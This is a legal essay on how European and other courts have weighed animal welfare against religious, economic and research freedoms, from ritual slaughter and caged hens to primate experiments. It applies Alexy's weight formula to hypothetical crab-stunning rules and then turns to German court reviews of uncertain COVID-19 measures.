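Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the decrees in Belgium's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law allowed such a rule. In *Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België e.a. and Others v LI and Others* (2020), the judges ruled that it did, against the advice of their Advocate General. They agreed that the Flemish decree restricted religious freedom, but thought the decree left the core of that freedom intact because it regulated only one part of the rite.

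The necessity stage was easier for the Flemish government than it might have been in 2002, because the EU's food safety authority had since concluded that stunning animals before slaughter is the best way to reduce their suffering. The EU judges treated this as a scientific consensus. At the balancing stage, they relied on research showing that stunning does not stop an animal from bleeding out, on society's growing concern for animals, and on the fact that believers could still buy meat from elsewhere.

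The German judges had considered imported meat too, but they saw it as a poor substitute because customers could not be sure how the animal had died. That difference matters as much as the change in the science. Whether a court accepts imports as a substitute determines whether it regards a stunning rule as an inconvenience for customers or a serious restriction of their religious life.

### Animal welfare as public morals

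After losing in Belgium, the religious organisations and several individual believers complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court applies a treaty that grants rights only to people and does not mention animal welfare. Under that treaty, a state may restrict religious practice only to protect public safety, public order, health, morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The human-rights judges therefore had to fit animal welfare under one of these aims, whereas EU judges could treat it as an aim in its own right because the EU treaties describe animals as sentient beings and require governments to consider their welfare.

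The European Court of Human Rights upheld both decrees unanimously in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024). It linked animal welfare to "morals", one of the grounds for limiting a right, and rejected the argument that morals concern only how people treat each other. In 2009 it had already accepted that Britain's ban on fox hunting protected morals, though that case concerned freedom of assembly and association. The court often interprets the European Convention on Human Rights in light of present-day ideas when deciding what a right covers, and it held that the same approach applies to the grounds for limiting a right. It concluded from the large majorities in the Belgian parliaments and similar laws in other countries that many people now regard animal welfare as a moral value.

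This reasoning does not give animals any rights. The judges weighed the believers' freedom against other people's moral concern about animals, and stressed that these were not two rights of equal value under the treaty.

A government defending a crab-stunning rule could also appeal to public morals. At the first stage, it would need to prove only that people consider it wrong to risk causing crabs pain, not that crabs feel pain. But this appeal may be weaker for animals that people dislike or ignore, however strong the evidence of their sentience. Public morals can also include prejudices. In the Belgian case, the judges also accepted the scientific consensus that stunning reduces suffering, so they did not have to rely on public opinion alone.

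### What the believers objected to

The Muslim applicants suspected that the decrees' real aim was to target their religion. They argued that lawmakers who cared about animals would have acted on industrial meat production, since ritual slaughter accounts for only a fraction of the animals killed in Belgium. Such suspicions have a historical basis. Germany first made stunning compulsory nationwide in April 1933, and the Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2002 that a German court had later found the purpose was to offend Jews. The European Court of Human Rights was satisfied by the legislative history of the Belgian decrees. Flanders, for instance, had appointed an independent intermediary who consulted Muslim and Jewish bodies, slaughterhouses and an animal-welfare group before proposing reversible stunning.

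The Jewish applicants argued that reversible stunning was no compromise, because any stunning makes the meat non-kosher. The judges declined to decide what Jewish or Islamic law requires, and courts have good reason to stay out of theology. But the judges still credited lawmakers with having looked for a proportionate alternative, and whether reversible stunning was an alternative depends on the believers' own rules. If the applicants described those rules correctly, it was not an alternative for them.

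The applicants also argued that relying on public morals allowed one part of the population to negate an essential part of another group's religious freedom because of its own views about animals. According to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules ban on the religious slaughter* (2024), Yohan Benizri, the president of Belgium's federation of Jewish organisations, likewise complained after the ruling that animal welfare had become "a matter of public morals that can trump the rights of minorities". The Flemish animal-welfare minister, Ben Weyts, said the door was now open to a ban throughout Europe. The judges had held only that the treaty permits such a rule, not that it requires one, and Brussels has rejected a similar proposal.

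The objection is serious because human-rights courts exist partly to protect minorities from popular laws. The judges answered mainly that states have a margin of appreciation in such matters, and that the Belgian parliaments and courts had thoroughly examined the effect on religious freedom. Their scrutiny is good evidence that lawmakers considered the minority's interests, but it doesn't show that they gave those interests enough weight.

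The believers' best argument was probably that hunters and anglers do not have to stun animals before killing them, even though their hobbies also cause suffering and, unlike ritual slaughter, are not protected by religious freedom. The judges replied that people kill wild animals under very different conditions from farmed ones, so the two situations were not comparable and the government did not have to justify treating them differently. Hunters cannot stun a deer before shooting it, but a government could ban recreational hunting, as Britain did with fox hunting, and choosing not to suggests how much weight it gives to animals. The German judges drew this inference in 2002, when they used the exceptions for hunting and pest control to show that animal protection could give way to religion too.

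Three of the judges disagreed with part of the reasoning. The majority had written that a measure is proportionate only if nothing less intrusive would achieve its aim. Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Kūris, objected that the court usually applies a less strict test to legislation, asking whether lawmakers stayed within the discretion the court allows them. Judge Yüksel wanted the court to focus on the balance between animal welfare and religious freedom, which the majority had mentioned only briefly. She also worried that by comparing methods of slaughter, judges might decide what is halal or kosher "enough".

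Her criticism is fair, because the majority never explains how much suffering stunning prevents or how much restriction of religious freedom that justifies. Formally, the court decided the case on necessity, and it relied heavily on the work of the Belgian parliaments and courts. The case is therefore a useful precedent on whether animal welfare can justify restricting a right, but much less useful for deciding how much animal welfare should count.

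### Egg producers and the law on hens

Animals have done better in disputes where the main opposing interest was money, although some of these cases never reached the balancing stage.

A 1987 German ordinance let egg producers keep each caged hen on 450 square centimetres of floor. North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review it. In 1999 the court compared this area with the roughly 690 square centimetres a resting hen takes up, and concluded that the hens could not all rest undisturbed at the same time. It declared the ordinance void because the Animal Welfare Act requires keepers to house animals according to their needs. The court did not have to rely on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which did not yet cover animals.

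The German government banned cages for laying hens in 2002, but brought back a larger version in 2006. It had originally planned to regulate only pig farming, and was under time pressure because the EU's court had already ruled against Germany for failing to implement the pig directives. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, refused to approve the pig rules unless they also allowed hens to be kept in "small colonies". The cabinet agreed and notified the European Commission before the ministry consulted the animal-protection commission, an advisory body it must consult under the Animal Welfare Act. According to a Bundestag note, the advisory body's meeting resulted in a request for a report within two years on how the new cages worked.

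Rhineland-Palatinate challenged the rules and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions on keeping laying hens unconstitutional* (2010) explains that the consultation was a formality because the government had already made up its mind. Parliament had required consultation in order to produce better rules for animals, so the government also violated Article 20a by ignoring that duty. The judges gave the authorities until the end of March 2012 to adopt new rules, without deciding whether small colonies were cruel.

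This kind of protection could be especially useful for animals whose sentience is uncertain. If a statute required ministers to consult a scientific committee before regulating the killing of crabs, a court could check whether the ministers had considered the committee's advice, and it would not need to decide what crabs feel. The weakness is that ministers can consider the advice properly and still decide against the animals.

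### When money was not a good enough reason

Male chicks of egg-laying breeds will never lay eggs and put on little meat, so German hatcheries used to kill about 45 million of them a year soon after they hatched. From 2014 authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop the killing, and two hatcheries sued. The law required a "reasonable cause" for killing an animal, and the judges interpreted this as requiring them to weigh the interests on both sides. In June 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that, with Article 20a in force, the hatcheries' economic interest alone could not justify the killing.

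The hatcheries nevertheless won. The state had tolerated the killing of male chicks for decades, and machines that could sex chicks inside the egg were nearly ready. The judges thought it would be unreasonable to make hatcheries raise the male chicks at great expense for a short time and then change their methods again. Saving that expense was a reasonable cause for continuing the killing until the machines became available. Parliament banned it from 2022.

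In 2003, Israel's Supreme Court considered whether regulations allowing the force-feeding of geese under certain conditions violated the country's law against cruelty to animals. Foie gras producers fed the geese through a tube to enlarge their livers. Noah, an animal-protection organisation, argued that the regulations were unlawful, and two of the three judges agreed. They accepted that people may use animals for food and that farmers need to earn a living, but they did not think that producing a delicacy justified so much suffering. Justice Grunis dissented, giving more weight to the farmers, who stood to lose an industry that the state had long permitted. The majority still let force-feeding continue until the spring of 2005.

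Austria's Constitutional Court also had to consider how much time to allow. In 2022 parliament banned new pig pens with fully slatted floors and no separate lying area, but let farmers use existing ones until the end of 2039. The province of Burgenland challenged this 17-year transition. In December 2023 the court agreed that farmers who had invested in the pens deserved some protection, but found that parliament had given their investments too much weight compared with animal welfare. It also saw no good reason to let established farmers use a method for so long when newcomers could not use it at all. The court struck down the deadline under the constitutional guarantee of equality, and in 2025 parliament replaced it with one in 2034.

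The producers' financial interests did not justify these practices permanently, but in every case they justified a delay in ending them. The delays were significant for the animals. A German hatchery could kill millions more chicks after the court had found that saving money was not a good reason to do so, and few of the pigs in Austrian pens live for even a year, let alone until 2034. Judges seem to treat suddenly losing an existing business as a much greater burden than never being allowed to start one. A crab-stunning rule should need only a short delay, because a restaurant can buy a stunner much faster than a farmer can rebuild a pigsty.

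The comparison is imperfect because not all of these cases were full proportionality reviews of a fundamental right. The Israeli judges interpreted a statute against cruelty, and the German judges asked what counted as a reasonable cause for killing a chick. In both cases the law already required anyone who harmed an animal to have a good reason, whereas the state would have to justify a new stunning rule to the cook.

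### Monkeys in Zurich

Scientists can invoke freedom of research as well as an economic interest. Switzerland's constitution protects that freedom, but it also protects the dignity of living creatures. Swiss law forbids an animal experiment if the harm is out of proportion to the expected gain.

In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court decided two cases about planned experiments on rhesus macaques in Zurich. The researchers wanted to study how the brain learns and adapts. For one project they would have restricted the monkeys' access to water so that the monkeys would perform tasks for a drink. The canton's veterinary office approved the projects, but its advisory commission on animal experiments appealed, and the cantonal authorities and courts sided with the commission.

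The Federal Supreme Court upheld the refusals because the distress to the monkeys was certain, while it was unclear whether or when the research would help patients. The judges also gave the monkeys' interests extra weight because primates are similar to humans. The court therefore decided both cases by balancing, and held that the monkeys' interests outweighed a fundamental right without finding that the researchers could have used a milder method.

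The judges gave basic research some weight, but they thought that a distant and uncertain medical benefit could not count as much as one that patients could expect soon. This is sensible, but it is a problem for anyone who cites the rulings in support of crabs. It is uncertain whether crabs are sentient, so a judge who discounted uncertain benefits in the same way would have to discount the benefit of stunning them.

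Similarity to humans may be a reasonable guide to what an animal can experience, but the Swiss judges used it partly as a reason to value the animal more highly. That reasoning would also be of little use to an advocate for a crab, or for any other being very unlike a human.

### A ban that cost people little

The German ban on sexual acts with animals also restricts a personal freedom, but the outcome of the challenge to it was easier to predict. Two people who felt sexually attracted to animals complained that the ban violated their right to sexual self-determination. The ban carries a fine and applies if someone uses an animal for sexual acts and thereby forces it into behaviour unnatural for its species.

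In *Verfassungsmäßigkeit des bußgeldbewehrten Verbots sexueller Handlungen mit Tieren* (2015), a three-judge chamber of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) refused to take up a complaint against the ban on sexual acts with animals. The judges accepted that the ban restricts a fundamental right, but found the restriction justified, citing the constitutional rank of animal protection and the principle of proportionality. They also rejected the argument that words in the ban such as "forces" and "unnatural" were too vague.

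The word "forces" narrows the rule and makes it easier to defend, because it ties the ban to harm done to the animal and not just to public disgust. It may also leave some acts unpunished. Frick (2025) argues in *Strafrechtlicher Tierschutz* that Germany should make such acts a crime again on animal-welfare grounds. A prison sentence would interfere more heavily with fundamental rights than a fine, so the judges' approval of the present rule would not automatically extend to it.

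### Suffering that nobody disputed

In all these cases everyone accepted that the animals could suffer. The German judges described animals as fellow creatures that feel pain. In the foie gras case, Justice Rivlin wrote that he had no doubt that animals experience joy, sorrow and fear. Any factual disputes were about how much a practice hurt or whether another method would hurt less. The applicants in the Belgian case even relied on the animals' capacity for pain, claiming that stunning also causes serious suffering.

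The rulings therefore give some idea of how judges weigh an animal's suffering against a person's freedom, but not of what they would do if the suffering might not exist. An advocate for hens has to show that a cage is too small, while an advocate for crabs would first have to persuade the judges that a realistic possibility of suffering deserves any weight, and then establish how much.

Judges have rarely faced this problem, partly because lawmakers have often decided it for them. The German stunning requirement in the butcher's case covers only warm-blooded animals, and the Flemish decree covers only vertebrates. Neither rule protects crabs, so nobody has a reason to go to court about whether protecting them is justified.

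The EU's slaughter regulation has much less detailed rules for farmed fish than for other farmed animals, which the religious organisations in the Belgian case considered unequal treatment. The EU judges accepted lawmakers' explanation that the scientific opinions on farmed fish were insufficient and that the economic effects needed more study. The missing science may have concerned how best to kill fish rather than whether they can feel pain. Either way, the judges allowed lawmakers to wait for better evidence, which left fish without more detailed protection in the meantime.

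In 2017, Italy's highest court upheld the conviction of a restaurant owner near Florence who had kept live crustaceans on ice. The judges thought custom might excuse cooking the animals alive, but not making them suffer beforehand, since the owner could have kept them in a water tank. Because the criminal case concerned an existing cruelty law, the judges did not have to ask whether a new restriction on restaurants was proportionate. They also treated the suffering as real and did not discount it for the chance that crustaceans feel nothing.

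## How certain the facts must be before a right is restricted

A court reviewing a new stunning rule would have to decide how much suffering should count if it might not exist, a question the Italian judges never faced. It would also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the state can make cooks pay for a precaution. Robert Alexy, the legal theorist who made the reliability of the facts a separate factor in balancing, has proposed a formula for such decisions. German judges do not calculate with it, and he did not design it for animals of doubtful sentience, but it is exact enough to work through for crabs. Doing so reveals choices that a judge could otherwise make without noticing.

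### Two laws of balancing

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from the "law of balancing", under which the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A *principle* is an aim, such as free expression or public health, that the state should realise as far as the facts and competing aims allow.

Alexy measures the importance of the competing principle by asking what would happen to it if the state did not act. For a rule that requires cooks to stun crabs before boiling them, the question is how badly crabs would fare without the rule. The judge therefore compares the harm the rule causes with the harm it would prevent.

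Three grades of harm are usually enough for this: light, moderate and serious. Alexy takes his examples from the Federal Constitutional Court, which treated compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets as a light burden on manufacturers. Since smoking is a grave danger to health, the warnings were clearly justified. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious burden.

He also uses a dispute about a satirical magazine, *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional judges considered this a serious restriction of free expression. They thought that "born Murderer", one of a series of joke surnames, had done moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. But "cripple" had humiliated the officer. The judges considered that harm serious too, and let that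 part of the award stand.

Under Alexy's other rule, the epistemic law of balancing, the more serious an interference with a right is, the more certain the premises behind it must be. The state would need stronger evidence to close restaurants than to make cooks spend a few minutes stunning a crab.

### How closely judges check a forecast

The epistemic law does not specify how certain the facts must be. Alexy takes his scale of certainty from the court's Codetermination judgment of 1979. Parliament had given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Companies and employers' associations challenged the statute as unconstitutional, and the court upheld it.

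According to the headnotes published by Haufe, a legal publisher, uncertainty about a law's effects does not stop parliament from passing it, even if a great deal depends on it. But uncertainty doesn't put parliament's forecast beyond review either. Every forecast includes a judgement of probability, and lawmakers must be able to show what they based it on. The judges then sorted their earlier decisions by how closely they had checked such forecasts:

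- At the lenient end, they had looked only for obvious errors, for example when they reviewed a treaty with East Germany in 1973 and a law on road haulage in 1975.
- In the middle, they had asked whether the forecast was defensible, as they did with laws on flour mills.
- At the strict end, they had examined the substance of the forecast in detail, as in the Pharmacy judgment, the 1975 abortion judgment and a 1977 case about life imprisonment.

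How closely judges examine a law depends partly on the importance of the interests at stake, which may belong to someone other than the person the law restricts. In the 1975 abortion case, the judges looked closely because the law might protect life too little.

A rule requiring cooks to stun crabs would probably get a lenient review, since the burden is small and nobody can be certain what crabs feel. If the government wanted to close the whole crab industry, judges would have reason to review the decision more strictly. It is less clear whether severe animal suffering could also justify a strict review, because the examples of strict review concern people's lives, liberty and occupations.

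In *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the constitutional lawyer Martin Borowski suggests that the constitutional court should check the judgments of ordinary courts more strictly when the interference with a right is more severe. It would look only for obvious errors if the interference is light, ask for a defensible judgment if it is moderate, and review the matter strictly if it is severe.

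### The weight formula

Alexy combines both laws in one fraction, which gives the weight of one principle relative to another:

> relative weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

*I* is the intensity of the harm to each principle, scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. *W* is the principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the particular case. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the premises about how the measure affects each principle, scored 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

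When a court reviews a restriction, the restricted right goes on top of the fraction and the reason for restricting it goes underneath. If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the reason, and the restriction is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the restriction is upheld, and a result of exactly 1 is a tie.

The intensities double from one grade to the next because Alexy thinks that a right's weight grows disproportionately as the interference becomes more serious. He illustrates this with a finer scale, which divides each of the three grades into three and runs from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street is the gravest interference for the most trivial reason, so freedom weighs 256 times as much as that reason. If the nine grades ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted one value from the other, freedom would lead by only 8.

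We can also use the formula to infer what judges must have assumed. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it described parliament's view of the drug's dangers as defensible but uncertain. On Alexy's scale, a serious danger to public health counts for 4, and evidence that is only plausible halves that to 2. The ban certainly restricted liberty, so the weight of that restriction is not reduced. If the judges had considered the restriction serious, it would have counted for 4 against 2 and the ban would have failed. Alexy concludes that they must have considered it moderate at most.

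### Three rules for crabs

Suppose crabs suffer seriously if they are sentient, so the harm to them scores 4. Suppose also that the burdens on people are certain and that both principles have the same abstract weight, so those weights cancel out. The table shows the relative weight of people's freedom under three possible rules.

| Rule | Burden on people | Suffering certain (R = 1) | Suffering plausible (R = 1/2) | Suffering not evidently false (R = 1/4) |
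|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stun crabs before boiling them | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ban crab farming | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Close the whole crab industry | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With the weakest evidence, possible suffering has a weight of 4 × 1/4 = 1. This equals the light burden of stunning, so the cases for and against the stunning rule tie. The farming ban fails on such evidence and needs plausible evidence to tie. Closing the industry ties only if the suffering is certain.

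A judge who had read the British review of the evidence would probably find it plausible that crabs suffer. The judge would then easily uphold the stunning rule and let parliament choose whether to ban farming, but would not let it close the industry.

The formula gives the same thresholds as Borowski's scale of review only when the suffering is serious. If boiling caused crabs only moderate pain, the stunning rule would need plausible evidence to tie, and the farming ban would need certainty to tie. Closing the industry would fail even with certainty.

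The assumption of equal abstract weights matters just as much. If a judge gave human freedom twice the abstract weight of animal protection, every figure in the table would double, and even the stunning rule would fail on the weakest evidence.

In a tie, the constitution neither requires the rule nor forbids it. Borowski points out that the choice belongs to parliament, not the constitutional court. He imagines a limit on nitrogen oxide from coal-fired power stations that sets operators' economic freedom against environmental protection under Article 20a, which also covers animals. If both principles weigh the same and the limit leaves each with a moderate loss, the court must accept it, and would have to accept a somewhat different limit too. Such ties are frequent because the scale is coarse. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, but it would work only if someone could tell its grades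 apart.

### When experts disagree about the danger

In the cannabis case, a dissenting judge thought the danger was small. In *Principios formales*, Alexy (2014) uses this disagreement to show how doubt gives parliament a choice. If the danger is serious and the restriction of liberty moderate, plausible evidence produces a tie, and the ban may stand. If the danger is light, the same evidence gives liberty a weight of 4, and the ban is disproportionate. Since both views of the danger were plausible, parliament could act on either.

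The farming ban in the table has the same numbers as the ban on cannabis, so a parliament that relied on the scientists who think crabs can suffer could adopt it. But the dissenting judge accepted that cannabis carried some danger, whereas a scientist who ties sentience to mammalian brain structures thinks that boiling a crab causes no suffering at all. Alexy's formula has no grade for the possibility that there is no victim. Its lowest grade of harm is 1, for light harm, and a zero would not help because nothing can be divided by zero. The doubt about sentience therefore has to go into R.

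Whether crabs are sentient, how much boiling hurts them and whether stunning helps are all questions of fact, but the formula has only one factor, R, for the reliability of the answers. A judge could set R by the least reliable of the three premises or multiply their reliabilities together. If each premise is rated plausible, or 1/2, the first method gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/8. The stunning rule passes under the first method and fails under the second.

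### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Alexy originally defined R as the reliability of empirical premises only. In 2014 he accepted that this was too narrow, because his epistemic law covers premises in general. He split R into empirical reliability, which concerns the facts, and normative reliability, which concerns the value judgements used to grade the harm. Each can be 1, 1/2 or 1/4, and the judge multiplies the two.

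One can be unsure both whether crabs feel pain and whether their pain should count as a serious harm. If both premises are plausible, R is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the stunning rule only ties with people's freedom. If the value judgement is plausible but the factual premise is merely not evidently false, R drops to 1/8, and people's freedom outweighs even this light precaution. If both premises are merely not evidently false, R is 1/16. Alexy welcomes this result because he thinks even the strongest reason for restricting a right should lose almost all its force if so little supports it.

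Alexy also explains why doubtful premises should count at all. People's rights would be safest if the state could restrict them only on proven facts, or had to assume whatever facts favoured the right. But lawmakers could then hardly act in fields such as environmental law, where they almost never have proof. Alexy weighs the protection of rights against the authority of an elected parliament to make important decisions, and concludes that parliament may rely on doubtful premises at a reduced weight. He does not count parliament's authority as an extra reason for the restriction. Otherwise, a disproportionate restriction could become lawful simply because parliament had chosen it.

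### When the harm to the crab needs justifying

In the table, the rule restricts cooks, and protecting the crab is the reason for the restriction. One could instead start with the harm to the crab, as the British ban on "avoidable" suffering does, and ask whether the cook's reasons justify it.

The crab's suffering then becomes the numerator and the burden on people the denominator, which inverts every figure in the table. The 1/4 for a stunning rule based on certain suffering becomes 4, which now means the crab's interest outweighs the cook's, and the ties are unchanged. Uncertain suffering still loses half or three quarters of its weight, because Alexy reduces the weight of whichever side relies on doubtful premises, whether that side defends a right or gives a reason to restrict it.

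The reversal therefore matters only if the law favours one side in a tie. On the usual definition, a restriction is disproportionate only if the harm to the right outweighs the gain, so it is proportionate when the two are equal. Borowski notes that this gives the government the benefit of the doubt, but stresses that the structure of balancing doesn't require it.

When the evidence for a stunning rule is the weakest, whether the rule is optional, barred or required depends on which side, if either, must show the greater reason, even though the evidence and the burdens stay the same. Under the usual definition, parliament may require stunning or leave cooks alone. If anyone who restricts people's freedom had to show a greater gain, the rule would fail. If anyone who might be hurting a sentient being had to show a greater reason, cooks would have to stun their crabs.

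Alexy's argument for admitting doubtful premises also starts from the person with the right. He holds that courts should assume the facts most favourable to a right, and that only parliament's authority weighs against doing so. If crabs had a fundamental right, this reasoning would therefore support presuming that they suffer. German law gives them no such right, so this part of the argument supports only the cook's case.

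### Small chances and large numbers

Calculating expected value means multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. R looks like a probability but behaves differently, especially for beings that are unlikely to be sentient.

If an animal has a 1% chance of suffering seriously, its expected suffering on Alexy's scale, where serious harm counts as 4, is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. That is far too little to justify even a light burden, which counts as 1. But if a judge classes the premise that the animal suffers seriously as not evidently false, the formula gives that premise a weight of 1/4, and the suffering counts as 4 × 1/4 = 1. This is 25 times as much and enough to tie with a light burden. An animal with a 0.1% chance would get the same weight, unless the judge dismissed its suffering as pure speculation. The formula doesn't set the point at which a premise becomes too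 weak to count.

One could reply that reliability is not meant to be a probability. If good research showed a 1% risk of serious suffering, the premise that this risk exists would be reliable, so the judge could set R at 1 and treat the small risk as a light harm. This is a reasonable way to use the formula, as long as the judge does not reduce the weight again for the same doubt. But it requires an agreed probability, and there is none for crabs.

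Extending R to nine grades would, in principle, let a judge represent a 1% chance fairly well, because the scale's minimum would fall to 1/256, or about 0.4%. But the judge would then have to distinguish nine degrees of reliability in research on crab brains. Alexy rejects a continuous scale from 0 to 1 for law because he thinks even light and serious harms can be hard to tell apart.

The formula also has no separate term for the number of animals. A judge could grade the suffering of a million crabs as more serious than that of one, but once the grade reaches 4, further crabs add nothing. The judge also cannot enter each crab as a separate reason, because crabs in danger of the same pain all raise the same concern. The formula allows several principles on one side, but according to Borowski their weights add up only to the extent that they differ in substance, as public health and environmental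 protection might.

Alexy's scale blocks the argument that people should raze London to protect its insects. Destroying a city is a serious burden, and the insects' suffering cannot count for more than 4 however many insects there are. Because that suffering is also uncertain, it weighs less than the burden on people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's imaginary panel favoured insects by multiplying tiny chances by enormous populations, which a judge using Alexy's scale never does.

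The drawback is that the formula also barely responds to numbers when they plainly matter. A rule that spares ten crabs from serious suffering gets the same score on the animals' side as a rule that spares ten billion. Likewise, a measure that ruins one chef and a measure that ruins every chef in the country can both score 4, unless the judge lowers the first score because only one person is affected.

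### Objections to the formula

Judges don't assign these numbers, and Alexy doesn't expect them to. He says the real premises are judgements about harm, importance and reliability, and the numbers only illustrate how those judgements fit together. On that view, the formula is an ordered checklist, and a judge who never mentions the reliability of the evidence has left something out, even if nobody could say whether to rate it 1/2 or 1/4.

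That answer is good but incomplete, and the formula also fits some kinds of case better than others. Alexy's examples are a dispute between a magazine and an individual, and rulings that upheld a statute, such as those on tobacco warnings and cannabis. When the German court strikes down a law at the balancing stage, it often relies on narrower grounds. In the Hesse case, it objected only to the burden on publishers of expensive books, and in the hoof trimmers case, only to the small benefit of extra training. A cook might therefore do better to show that a stunner would ruin small restaurants, or that it barely helps the crab, than to argue that freedom outweighs animal protection.

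The choice of numbers is a weakness too. "Light", "moderate" and "serious" put harms in order, but they don't imply that a serious harm is four times as bad as a light one. If the grades were 1, 3 and 9, with R unchanged, two of the three ties in the table would disappear. The stunning rule would pass even on the weakest evidence, since 9 × 1/4 is more than 1, and the farming ban would pass on plausible evidence. Alexy's reason for using steadily multiplying grades supports 1, 3 and 9 just as well as 1, 2 and 4. There is also a separate, larger dispute about whether anyone can compare such different harms at all.

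Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, accepts Alexy's two laws but argues that the formula misstates them. He treats the laws as separate limits, so a measure that breaks either one should fail at once. The formula instead lets a good score on evidence make up for a bad score on harm. A measure that seriously harms one principle and only moderately benefits another can therefore pass if the evidence for the harm is weak enough, when it should already have failed. Duarte also finds nothing in the laws about abstract weight, and he asks why doubt about the size of a harm should always make it count for less, when the true harm could as easily be greater than the estimate.

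He would replace the formula with two tests. The gain must be at least as great as the loss, and so must the certainty of the factual premises, with all three graded on the same scale. For the three rules in the table, his tests set the same thresholds as the formula. A stunning rule has a loss of 1, so it needs the lowest degree of certainty. The farming ban needs plausible evidence, and closing the industry needs certainty.

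The results differ if crabs suffer only moderately. On the weakest evidence, the formula reduces the gain of stunning them from 2 to 1/2, which is less than the burden of 1, so the rule fails. The rule passes Duarte's tests because the gain of 2 exceeds the burden of 1, and the lowest degree of certainty is enough for so small a burden. As long as the burdens on people are certain, any measure that passes under the formula also passes his tests, so a cautious parliament can adopt more measures under his tests.

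In 2014, Alexy had already defended joining the two laws. He argued that both start from the weight of the interference, which depends on its intensity and on the abstract weight of the right. This gives abstract weight a place in the laws, but it doesn't show that judges should multiply harm by reliability. Duarte objects that the formula determines which side prevails, while the laws only set limits. That objection is easier to answer, because a court can read any result up to 1 as permitting the measure, as Borowski in effect does.

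The two approaches differ most if the harm to the crab is what needs justifying. Under the formula, weak evidence of suffering makes that harm easier to justify. Under Duarte's tests, a law that lets cooks boil crabs unstunned inflicts a loss of 4 for a gain of 1, and fails however weak the evidence that crabs suffer. Weak evidence would even be a second reason to reject the law, because so great a loss requires certainty. Duarte is writing about conflicts between constitutional norms, where each side clearly has something to lose. Applied to beings that may feel nothing, his tests could protect even houseplants unless we first decided when a possible loss counts as a loss.

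## How courts reviewed COVID-19 measures while the facts were uncertain

Alexy's formula includes a grade for the evidence available on the day of the decision, but it has no term for what the state could still find out or how long a restriction has lasted. Courts had to deal with both during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments restricted almost everybody's rights before scientists knew how well the measures worked. The disease was clearly dangerous, but it was uncertain whether, for example, a curfew prevented infections or pupils could stay at school if they took regular tests.

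### The federal emergency brake

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 automatically imposed restrictions on any city or district where the seven-day rate of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. Members of one household could then meet only one other person and that person's children under 14. Between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., people could go out only for reasons such as work, medical emergencies or caring for someone. If the rate exceeded 165, schools had to stop teaching in classrooms. The rules expired on 30 June.

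In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the curfew and the limits on meeting people. It started from the principle that if a law seriously restricts rights, the state may not simply resolve factual doubts against the people it restricts. But if the law protects important constitutional interests and reliable knowledge is hard to obtain, judges ask only whether the lawmakers' forecast was *tenable*, meaning a defensible reading of the information available when they passed the law. If the forecast later proves wrong, the law can become unconstitutional for the future, but this doesn't make it invalid from the start.

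The evidence of danger was strong. More than 5,000 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care when parliament acted, and only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of vaccine. The evidence on curfews was much weaker, because experts could not fully separate the effect of curfews from that of other measures in force at the time.

The judges accepted a chain of better-supported points instead. Most infections happened indoors, where distancing, masks and ventilation were less reliable. People were also less careful in the evening when they felt unobserved. A curfew would prevent some visits and shorten others, and the police could enforce it without entering anyone's home. The studies parliament had cited did not suggest that curfews were plainly useless or made things worse.

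Every step in this argument concerned events that someone could in principle count, such as visits and infections, whereas a crab's pain can't be counted this way and has to be inferred from its behaviour.

The ruling on schools, Federal Constitutional Court (2021), involved a heavier burden. The president of the German Teachers' Association estimated that each pupil had lost between 350 and 800 hours of classroom lessons since March 2020. Parents and pupils argued that schools could have stayed open with two tests a week. A group of statisticians in Munich thought this would curb the virus better than closing schools, but none of the other experts the court consulted thought it was clearly better. Some thought open schools would need at least laboratory (PCR) tests, but the Charité hospital in Berlin said there was not enough capacity for those.

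This dispute shows how doubt can decide a case at the necessity stage. A milder alternative counts against a measure only if it is *clearly* as effective. Nobody could establish that testing met this standard, so it failed as an alternative. The uncertainty therefore worked against the pupils, despite the principle the judges had started from.

At the balancing stage, the judges called the school closures a serious interference with education. They still upheld them, partly because schools closed only at the higher infection rate and the states had to provide distance learning wherever possible. The judges also gave great weight to the closures' short duration.

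### Vaccination of care staff

In December 2021, parliament required staff in hospitals, care homes and similar institutions to show proof of vaccination or recovery from the disease. Those who refused risked a fine or a ban from their workplace. The aim was to protect frail patients, for whom vaccines often work less well.

The doubtful premise was that the vaccines would work against the Omicron variant, which had only just appeared. The older Delta variant still caused more than 99% of new infections. Most scientists thought that vaccinated people were less likely to catch and pass on the virus, and early data suggested that a booster would give some protection against Omicron, even if it faded sooner. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) found this evidence sufficient for lawmakers to act without waiting to learn more about a variant that was about to spread.

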